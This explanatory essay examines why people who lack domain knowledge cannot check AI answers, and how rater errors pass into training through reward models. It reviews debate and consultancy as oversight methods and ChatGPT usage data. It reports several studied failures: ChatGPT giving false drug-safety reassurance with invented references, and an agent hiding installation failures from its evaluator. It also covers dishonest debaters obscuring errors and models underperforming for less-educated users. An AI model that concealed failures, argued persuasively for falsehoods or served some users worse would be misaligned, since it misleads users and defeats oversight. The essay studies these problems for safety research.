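# Why the people who most need AI answers are least able to check them

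## When the person asking cannot check the answer

People often ask AI assistants about medicine, law or software because they do not know the subject, which also makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer. This problem can also affect how the assistants are trained, since developers train them partly by asking people which answers they prefer. AI safety researchers study the problem under the name "scalable oversight", which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not evaluate unaided.

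Suppose a patient who takes verapamil for high blood pressure catches COVID-19, and a doctor prescribes the antiviral Paxlovid. The patient and the pharmacist each ask an AI assistant whether the two drugs are safe together. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) describes how researchers at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT this question. ChatGPT answered that there were no reported interactions, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far.

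The pharmacist has reason to doubt that answer. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which blocks a liver enzyme to slow the breakdown of the active antiviral. The liver clears verapamil largely through the same enzyme. Anyone who knows this expects verapamil to build up in the blood, so "none reported" looks wrong even without looking it up. The patient might have questioned an answer that was about the wrong drug or contradicted itself, but this one is fluent, consistent and spells both drug names correctly.

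Only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers satisfied the pharmacists, but that version is long out of date. The case illustrates what a reader can notice rather than how often assistants fail now. Later systems still made similar mistakes. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 questions from patients to four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reported that Copilot and Gemini fell short of specialist pharmacists on medicines questions, though most of the chatbots' answers carried little risk of harm.

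Omissions can be harder to notice than false statements. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* found that the chatbot's typical answer scored well for both accuracy and safety, but 9% of the answers left out a critical warning. A reader who doesn't already know the warning belongs there has no reason to suspect that it is missing.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many more errors an expert catches. Three doctors read ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 medicines questions, nearly all from physicians at a German university hospital. A specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 39 of the answers, a first-year resident in 32, and a resident with four years' experience in only 23. The counts did not rise steadily with experience,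 and with one doctor at each level, the differences may be personal. Nobody had an answer key, so the higher counts could include false alarms. The same doctors also read human physicians' answers to the same questions, where the errors were often omissions. The specialist found errors in 12 of these answers and the two residents in 4 and 5, which fits the idea that deep knowledge matters most for noticing what is missing.

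All three readers were doctors, though, and people can catch some errors with much less than a medical degree. One of ChatGPT's answers described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A diabetic patient who injects it every day would have caught the mistake as fast as the specialist did.

### Need, and two things it can mean

Need here is the gap between what a person knows and what they must know to make the decision. To decide whether to take the first Paxlovid tablet tonight, the patient has to know whether it interacts with verapamil, how strongly at this dose, and what a doctor would change. The pharmacist knows most of that and so has less need. But need also depends on the decision. To decide whether to ring the pharmacy first, the patient only has to know that medicines sometimes interact.

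People who ask a question because they don't know a subject also lack much of the knowledge they would need to recognize a wrong answer. Medical advice is often what economists call a credence good, meaning a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

Checking an answer takes domain knowledge, meaning what a person knows about the subject of the question, as distinct from general education or intelligence. Everyone lacks it on some subjects, as the pharmacist does when asking the same assistant about a boundary dispute with a neighbour. A patient who left school at fifteen and has taken verapamil for ten years may know more about its hazards than a professor of history. The claim that assistants mislead the poor or the badly schooled is therefore a separate one.

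General disadvantages, such as little schooling or weak English, can keep a person from following the leaflet in the box or describing the problem well enough to get a useful answer. They may also make the answer worse. Krichevsky and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT did badly partly because the questions were in German and its training text was overwhelmingly English. The people asking were physicians, so language can put experts at a disadvantage too.

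Researchers often measure how much people trust advice when the question is whether they can tell good advice from bad. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people short health conversations with a chatbot, five of which contained advice that the researchers had labelled inaccurate. Between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that a given piece of bad advice was accurate, so many lay people could recognise it. They did best on heartburn and a child's fever, and worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, perhaps because more people have experienced the first two, but with only one bad answer per complaint it is hard to say. Self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust in the advice. This is weak evidence about whether literacy helps people spot bad advice, because the statistical model related literacy to trust in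 all the answers, good and bad together, and did not test whether more literate participants were better at telling them apart. The sample also included only six people who described themselves as lacking confidence with health information.

### Four ways to check

A person who doubts an answer can check it against what they already know, test the result, consult a source, or wait and see what happens. The patient in the example lacks the relevant knowledge, so only the other three options remain.

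If someone asks an AI whether two medicines are safe to take together, testing the answer means taking both and watching for dizziness, which is the harm they were trying to avoid. One dose without dizziness would not show that the next was safe.

Consulting a source is the patient's best hope, and it is a real one. The leaflet in the box has a section on other medicines, and a phone call to the pharmacy costs little. When the French medicines agency counted eight cases of side effects in patients who had followed AI advice, one of whom went to hospital, its recommendation was to check every answer against the leaflet or with a health professional, as Loupia (2026), in *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*, reported. (Most of the cases were dosing errors, according to Claereboudt (2026), in *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses*, so they are not evidence about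 interactions.)

But an answer like "no reported interactions" gives a person no reason to check it. The assistant's references may not help either. In the Long Island study, the researchers asked ChatGPT for references every time, but it supplied them with only eight of its 39 answers, and all eight sets included works that did not exist. A patient can catch an invented reference by looking for it and failing to find it, but with a genuine one the patient has to judge the source. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of Thai-language questions about medicines, Copilot cited both the website of Britain's National Health Service and Pantip, a Thai discussion forum, and a reader who knows neither has to work out which to believe.

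A good source can also answer only part of the question. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) reports that MIND, a language model for psychiatric patients, generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. MIND's developers think a clinician should usually answer those anyway, because so much depends on the patient's circumstances. A pharmacist who reads a warning about verapamil can weigh it against the dose and the patient's other conditions, but the patient can read the same warning and still not know whether to take the tablet.

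Waiting for the outcome works only if it arrives soon enough to matter and can be clearly traced to the advice. Someone who feels faint three days into COVID-19 may well blame the virus rather than the advice they followed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who received clear feedback with people who received none. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, and could then change their answers. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the experimenters treat the two models as equally persuasive for this group.

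Jones and colleagues note that in older experiments with human advisers, some people learned whom to trust without any feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. This works only for people whose own guesses are good, so it still depends on domain knowledge.

Someone who has never programmed can still check a script that an AI assistant writes to rename a thousand holiday photographs by date. They copy the folder, run the script on the copy and look at the file names. The test takes a minute, a bad result leaves the original photographs untouched, and the script is clearly what caused it. They can catch a wrong answer because judging the file names doesn't require knowing how to write the script.

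By running the code, the novice learns that the script worked on these photographs, but not whether it would handle a file with a missing date. In a more ambitious program, a successful run could also leave the novice unaware of a security hole that an attacker might find next year. Code can therefore have omissions like the missing warning. Still, the contrast shows that ignorance of a subject makes an answer uncheckable only when the other three routes are also closed, slow or dangerous.

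### Users, raters and judges

An evaluator is anyone whose verdict on an answer counts, and three kinds matter here. A user asks for their own purposes and acts on the answer. A rater is paid to score or compare a model's answers. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which answer is right in an oversight experiment. The experimenter who sets up such a test has the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the judge. The experimenter can therefore count false positives, the wrong answers that the judge accepts as right, but nobody counts them for the patient at the pharmacy counter.

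Evaluators' judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. First, a model writes two answers to the same question, and an evaluator picks the better one. For the verapamil question, one answer might give the false reassurance and the other might advise calling the pharmacist before the first dose.

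The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score, r, that predicts which answer people would prefer. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if seven in ten raters pick the false reassurance over the correct answer, the best fit scores the reassurance about 0.85 points higher.

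In the last stage, the developer uses the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. No one has to read these answers, so a mistake that raters made on a few hundred comparisons can affect replies to questions no rater saw.

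Raters' mistakes therefore enter training when they compare answers, and the reward model passes them on. A user's mistake first causes harm outside training, when the patient takes the tablet. It also enters training if the developer collects thumbs-up ratings and treats them as preferences. A judge's mistake distorts the result of an experiment, and would distort a model only if someone used the verdicts as rewards. For code, a developer can sometimes avoid relying on raters, users or judges by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests.

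Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 475 people online and asked them to research whether sentences from the Gemini assistant's answers were accurate. The raters were screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Some of the remaining errors were true sentences that raters rejected or cases where a rater declined to decide, rather than false sentences that raters accepted. These raters could also search the web, which gave them an advantage over a rater who works from the text alone.

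Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good. They prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight", because readers may take "scalable" to mean only supervising more cases. Both terms describe the aim of getting better judgments from evaluators who have less knowledge than the system they are evaluating.

Researchers have mainly tested two arrangements, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, an adviser argues for an answer, which may be right or wrong, to a judge who knows less about the subject. The judge can question the adviser before deciding whether to accept the answer. In debate, two advisers argue against each other in front of the judge. Researchers hope that each adviser will expose the other's errors, so that the judge only needs to follow the dispute, not know the subject.

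An ordinary chat with an assistant looks much like consultancy, because the patient hears one adviser make one case. The experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer still, since its model defended whichever answer the experimenters assigned. Commercial assistants are not normally told to defend a falsehood, and their users can ask someone else. But asking a second assistant would not create a debate, because neither would read the other's answer and both might make the same mistake. In a debate over the verapamil question, an opponent would have a reason to bring up ritonavir and the liver, and the patient would at least learn that there was something to ask the pharmacist about.

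## Theory: what should follow if evaluators cannot tell right from wrong

Philosophers and economists described the patient's position long before chatbots existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the question of how laypeople should choose between rival authorities back to that passage.

In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. A shopper can judge a coat before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but a patient who recovers from an appendix operation may never learn whether the operation was necessary. Sellers can profit from this ignorance, especially when the same firm diagnoses the problem and charges for fixing it.

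This theory fits the buyers of AI advice better than the sellers. A dishonest mechanic knows the truth and hides it, but an AI assistant can give wrong advice without anyone at the company that makes it knowing the advice is wrong. Fines and guarantees would give the company a reason to look harder for errors, but they would not make the errors easier to find.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they don't have the experts' reasons. Goldman thinks this goes too far. A patient who has never heard of liver enzymes can still have good reasons to think that the pharmacist has good reasons for the advice. It is less clear what the patient's reasons would be if the adviser were a machine.

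### What a novice can go on

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. The novice might draw on five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified assessors think of them, including the bodies that award credentials
- their interests and biases
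- their track records

The experts' arguments are of limited help to novices, because they rest mostly on claims that only an expert could assess. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, accepts that novices do badly when they try to settle the disputed issue themselves. Goldman suggests that they watch the exchange instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. They are almost no evidence when they come from an AI, because language models write smoothly even when they are wrong. Unanswered objections might still be informative, but an ordinary chat has no opposing expert to raise them.

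Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose two assistants each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the user initially considers both answers equally likely. One "yes" makes "yes" 80% likely. A second "yes" raises that to 94% if the assistants make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 80% if the second assistant always gives the same answer as the first. Different companies train their assistants on much of the same public text, so real assistants probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

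Exam scores and specialist reviews give AI systems credentials of a sort. But companies replace their models every few months, whereas a licensed doctor's knowledge changes slowly. A model that scores well on exam questions also may not do as well on the questions patients ask.

Interests are a good clue when they differ between experts. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies all have a stake in giving answers that users like, though they rarely have a stake in one answer about verapamil over another. Goldman warns that a novice will struggle to see a bias that a whole field shares.

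Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can see whether an astronomer's eclipse prediction was right, even though they could not have made it themselves. In principle, an AI model's track record should be easier to establish than a doctor's, because a developer can test the model on thousands of questions with known answers. But an individual user sees far fewer outcomes, and participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did not learn to ignore a bad model without seeing outcomes.

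So independent agreement, credentials and track records are still useful, but less so. They are evidence of how often an assistant is right in general, but the patient wants to know whether one particular answer is right.

### Which questions people ask

How often users catch an assistant's errors also depends on what they choose to ask about. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone could ask about 100 topics. They would catch 80% of the errors in the 50 topics they know from work or long experience, and 20% in the other 50. Their average across topics is 50%.

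But people have less reason to ask about what they already know. Say this person asks one question about each of 5 familiar topics (10% of them) and each of 30 unfamiliar ones (60%). If errors are equally common everywhere, the share they catch is

(5 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2) / 35 = 10 / 35, or about 29%.

A researcher who picked topics at random and tested the same person on them would report 50%, which is far too flattering a picture of daily use. The general formula is

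detection across questions = detection across topics + (covariance of detection and asking) / (average asking rate).

The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is negative when people ask more about topics where they catch a smaller share of errors. Here it is −0.075, and dividing it by the average asking rate of 0.35 gives the drop of 21 points. If the assistant also made errors twice as often on the unfamiliar topics, perhaps because those topics were obscure, the person would catch only about 25% of the errors they encountered.

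None of this shows that people ask this way. A programmer who has an assistant write routine code all day does the opposite. Swapping the two asking rates in the example raises detection to 71%.

### What approval rewards

Now suppose that a developer trains the assistant on users' approval. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, a the chance that a user approves a right answer, and b the chance that a user approves a wrong one. Then

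approval = (1 − e)a + eb.

Take users with little domain knowledge, who approve 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time. Approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The developer can raise it by making the assistant right more often, or by making its wrong answers easier to accept. An expert who approves only 10% of wrong answers rewards the two changes very differently:

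| Evaluator | Approval at the start | After halving errors | After raising b by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little domain knowledge (b = 0.7) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expert (b = 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Making errors more convincing adds 0.02 for both the users and the expert. Halving the errors also adds 0.02 for the users, but it adds 0.08 for the expert.

Halving the error rate e adds e(a − b)/2 to approval, and raising b by 0.1 adds 0.1e. The first gain is 5(a − b) times the second, whatever the error rate. The relative reward for the two changes is therefore the same for a very accurate assistant as for a poor one, and it depends only on a − b, which is how much more readily the evaluator approves right answers than wrong ones. Making fewer errors adds no approval if a and b are equal, and it lowers approval if users prefer the wrong answer, as when seven raters in ten choose the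 false reassurance about verapamil.

The formula does not show which change training would make, because that depends on how hard each change is. Halving its errors may require knowledge the model lacks, while a confident tone requires only a change of style. Style can also raise a and b together. A style that made people 5 percentage points more likely to approve any answer would add 0.05, which is more than halving the errors would add for the users in the table. But showing its reasoning might make an assistant's right answers more convincing and its wrong ones less so, which would widen the gap between a and b.

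Developers also have better signals than user approval, such as tests for code and grades from specialists. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that training still relies heavily on expert labels and ratings by other models where no program can verify an answer. The argument applies to whatever part of training depends on evaluators for whom a − b is small.

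### Why more raters may not help

Whether adding raters would fix the problem depends on why raters make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of 11 raters is right 92% of the time, and that of 101 raters is right more than 99.99% of the time.

Random mistakes by raters do little damage to a reward model. If 90% of raters would choose the right answer, the formula that turns choices into scores puts it 2.2 points ahead of the wrong one. If a fifth of the raters instead choose at random, the share falls to 82% and the lead to 1.5 points. The right answer still scores higher, and collecting more ratings makes this clearer.

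Raters who do not know that ritonavir slows the breakdown of verapamil all err in the same direction, so asking a thousand of them measures their mistaken preference very precisely without correcting it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this contrast. It starts from an earlier result that unlimited comparisons reveal which behaviour evaluators would consider best, provided they see everything the AI did and their choices contain only the random noise that reward models assume. The paper then considers an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and relies on a belief about the rest. The evaluator chooses as sensibly as before, given that belief, but RLHF with unlimited data now favours whatever looks best to someone who holds it.

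In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the agent can have the computer discard it. When the log contains no message, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried that step. If the evaluator seldom suspects concealment, training teaches the agent to hide failures. They call this "deceptive inflation".

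Suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a sceptical evaluator takes this as a sign that the agent skipped the step. Training then favours long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. The paper calls this "overjustification" and compares it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. It also proves that training produces at least one of the two faults whenever the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best.

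A patient who rates the Paxlovid answer sees the whole answer, but the mathematics still applies if the unobserved part of the world is the drug interaction. The patient would read the same reassuring sentence whether or not the drugs were safe together, and so has to infer whether they are.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they say one of those successes was luck. No company knows its raters' beliefs about pharmacology in that much detail. For evidence from outside such toy cases, Lang and colleagues cite work including Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments on evaluators with limited time.

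### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other and rewarding the one that convinces a human judge. Its central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each side does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose any dishonesty. The judge then has to check only the point where the two sides finally disagree.

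They illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many fall in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so Alice has to inflate one of them to reach 169. Bob points to the false figure, and Alice then has to split that range. After about ten rounds, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 899 is prime. The judge can check that claim (899 is 29 × 31), and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

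Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems take, to estimate which problems a judge could settle with the help of debate. A judge who can only do quick calculations can solve only problems with quick solutions when working alone. If someone proposes an answer, the judge can also handle problems like sudoku, where an answer may be hard to find but is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve using a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE.

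The judge also has little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed step and 3 to check it.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who can get the last step right. The second assumption matters most for a person without domain knowledge. A debate about verapamil might narrow to whether the Paxlovid leaflet mentions it, which the patient can look up. But if it narrows to whether the extra verapamil in the blood would be too little to matter at this dose, the patient could follow every sentence and still have no way to decide.

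Irving and colleagues themselves worry that a judge who already believes a falsehood may go on believing it whatever the opponent argues, and that a dispute about a long proof may end at a step full of terms the judge has never met. They expect debate to work only above some threshold of judging ability, and leave experiments to determine whether people reach it. The judge's patience may also be a limit. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater can stall until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression.

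The theorems show how to extend good judgement from small questions to large ones. They cannot correct a judge's mistaken belief about the last step, because they define the correct answer in terms of the judge's own verdicts on small questions.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Experiments with debate ran into a different problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had human debaters argue about physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

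Large numbers provide a simple example of this problem. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and for some huge numbers nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these statements must be false. The honest debater knows that but cannot tell which one without factoring the number, and the same problem recurs every time the range is split. In the earlier example, Bob could always point to the false half only because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power.

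Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they could not find a way to tell the physics arguments apart from honest ones. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. A judge who checks a step at random will nearly always find that it holds, just as in an honest argument.

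They also doubt that experts' knowledge always breaks down into steps that a layperson can check. An expert may be rightly confident of an answer because of long experience but have no short argument for it. Two of their honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps before they were half written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each step in a 60-step argument should be only 55% sure that all the steps hold, assuming the doubts are independent.

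*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. The honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. If an AI drafted legal contracts, for example, a person would have to judge only a few sentences of each. But the method requires someone who can write the complete argument, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that experts always can.

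*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the debaters can again leave most of the argument unwritten. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, not find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

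Suppose one claim in ten is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. A prover therefore gains nothing from hiding an error so well that it cannot find the error itself.

The drawback is that some true arguments lose as well. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that can survive small doubts about its parts. If two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, about a quarter of those would have to collapse before the majority disappeared, so a claim about the majority is sturdy. A proof in which each of a thousand steps must hold is fragile, and the estimator can defeat it by doubting every step slightly. "Safe together" looks fragile in the same way,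 since one overlooked enzyme overturns it however many other checks come out well. The method at least fails in the safer direction, by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. (An early version of the main proof contained an error, which three of the co-authors have since fixed.)

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that real debaters will be evenly matched or that one of them will be truthful. They design methods in which a single AI proves its answer to a much weaker checker. One method works if errors in a small share of the underlying human judgements would not change the conclusion, because the checker can then test a sample. To make conclusions less sensitive to such errors, they suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This deals with random mistakes, but the majority can still be wrong if everyone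 lacks the same piece of pharmacology.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which people can recognise even if they could never control the robot. The novice with the holiday photographs is in the same position. For many of the tasks people give assistants, being able to recognise a good result may be all the oversight they need.

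Some claims are harder to check than others. A person can confirm that two drugs interact by finding a page in a reference work that describes the interaction. The reassuring answer, that the drugs do not interact, is harder to check because the person has to look everywhere an interaction might appear, or trust somebody who has.

People can also benefit from advice they cannot check. Someone who would guess right half the time does much better by following an assistant that is right 80% of the time, even if they never notice its errors. Patients have always relied on doctors in much this way. Whether relying on the assistant helps depends on the alternative and on how much harm the errors do. If the same person would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the assistant has made things worse.

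A person may be better off following an assistant whose answers they cannot check, so not every uncheckable answer is harmful. But this does not weaken the argument about training, because the same person may still approve the assistant's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones.

### Four predictions

If the argument is correct, researchers should find the following:

1. People ask most about the subjects in which they catch the fewest errors. Records that showed people mainly handing over work they already understood would count against this.

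2. On those subjects, ratings track correctness poorly. When experts and non-experts rate the same answers, a − b should be clearly smaller for the non-experts.

3. Training on the approval of such evaluators makes them accept more wrong answers. A rise in approval alone would not show this, since a more accurate assistant would also earn more approval. The experimenter needs the ground truth, to measure b separately before and after training.

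4. Debate helps only when the judge can check the decisive point. Elasky and colleagues report a pattern like this among AI judges: debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge actually checked what the critic said. The prediction would fail if debate helped just as much when the last step was beyond the judge.

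## Records of live assistants: what people ask, what they are told and how they rate it

If people ask most about the subjects they know least, the records of AI assistants should show signs of it. The largest published set comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a random sample of messages by topic and purpose. They report that by July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT and were sending it 18 billion messages a week.

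The sample contains one message from each of 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the paper. OpenAI's own announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million conversations. Taking one message from each keeps long chats from dominating the results. The sample excludes children, people who were not logged in, people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and business and school accounts. Employees probably use their work accounts mostly for tasks they understand, so excluding those accounts may make ChatGPT's users look less knowledgeable about their questions than they are.

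Nobody on the research team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of the categories the researchers had described to it. To compare occupations and education levels, the team used a system that hid individual users' details from the researchers, which *How People Use ChatGPT* calls a data clean room. They published no figures for groups of fewer than 100 people.

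These precautions protect users, but they mean that nobody checked whether ChatGPT's answers were right. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the researchers compared the model's category labels with human ones on only 149 conversations, from a public collection called WildChat.

### What people ask for

Chatterji and colleagues sort messages into three purposes. In an "asking" message, the user wants information or advice. In a "doing" message, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or a program. In an "expressing" message, the user wants neither. OpenAI reports that 49% of messages are asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. The patient's question about verapamil would count as asking, and the request for a script to rename holiday photographs as doing.

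The labels "asking" and "doing" describe only what a message requests, and nothing in the data shows how much the user knew. A message labeled "asking" could come from a cardiologist who wants to know about a new drug trial and knows enough to doubt a bad answer. If a tenant has ChatGPT write a legal letter to the landlord, that counts as "doing", even though the tenant may have no idea whether the law in the letter exists.

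A comparison between occupations shows that the "asking" label is a poor measure of ignorance. According to Solveo, 47% of work messages in computer-related jobs were asking, compared with 32% in nonprofessional jobs. Programmers probably don't know less about their own work than other people know about theirs. People who know a field well may have more questions about it.

The topics of the messages are a slightly better guide. Practical guidance, information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, the user supplies a text for ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or criticise. Someone who wants an email shortened knows what it was supposed to mean, and will usually notice if the new version means something else. Requests like this count against the prediction, except where the user wants a translation into a language they can't read.

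Roughly another tenth of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching. Students almost always lack the knowledge to check the answer, though they may learn of an error later from a teacher or an exam. Search Engine Journal reports that only 4.2% of messages are about programming, where users can often check an answer by running the code.

People also use ChatGPT differently at work than outside it. In the 2025 data, 56% of work messages asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The pattern persisted as ChatGPT grew past a billion users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it, while asking is still the largest category outside work. Most people know their own job better than they know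 medicine or law, so this is roughly what we would expect if people delegated familiar work and asked about unfamiliar subjects. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. It still covers only accounts that individuals manage and also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI expects the figures to understate business and technical use. The data probably omit many experienced programmers who hand over routine code, the clearest case of people delegating work they understand.

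Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide some independent evidence in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the OpenAI paper but uses different data. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. In each country, 55% to 64% of the conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework.

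The pair first sorted the conversations using OpenAI's fixed list of topics, then had software group them by content. In the second grouping, health and wellness was the largest theme in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Under OpenAI's list, these conversations had been counted under broader topics such as information seeking. A health conversation might be about a drug interaction or how to sleep better, so these percentages don't show how often a wrong answer would have been dangerous.

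The share of conversations in which people delegated a task to ChatGPT also rose in this sample, from under 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% by late 2025. The participants came from a website for paid online work and two-thirds were men, so they may not be typical of their countries. Still, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make a good case that WildChat is less typical. Programming's share is four to seven times as large in WildChat as in their sample, so WildChat is an awkward choice for checking OpenAI's classifier.

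The records give the first prediction some support. People ask many questions outside work, often about health, but they also bring ChatGPT a lot of text that they understand well. Usage records show how often people ask about each subject, but not how many errors they would catch in the answers. A researcher could measure this by collecting chat histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, and then testing each participant on the subjects they had asked about.

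### What different people are told

Usage records also don't show whether some people get worse answers than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested this on three language models, using questions from two datasets that test truthfulness and factual accuracy and varying the asker's command of English, education and country of origin. The models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to people with weaker English, people with less education and people from outside the United States, and refused to answer them more often.

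This audit measures how often an assistant is wrong, not whether anyone notices. But a person who has little schooling and also lacks domain knowledge would receive more wrong answers and catch fewer of them. Refusals do less harm in this respect, because the person knows they have no answer and can ask somebody else.

The audit appeared in March 2026 but tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which date from 2023 and 2024 and which their makers have since replaced several times. The results show that a language model can treat people this way, but they are a poor guide to how often current assistants do. Real users also seldom state their education or nationality, though every message shows how well they write English.

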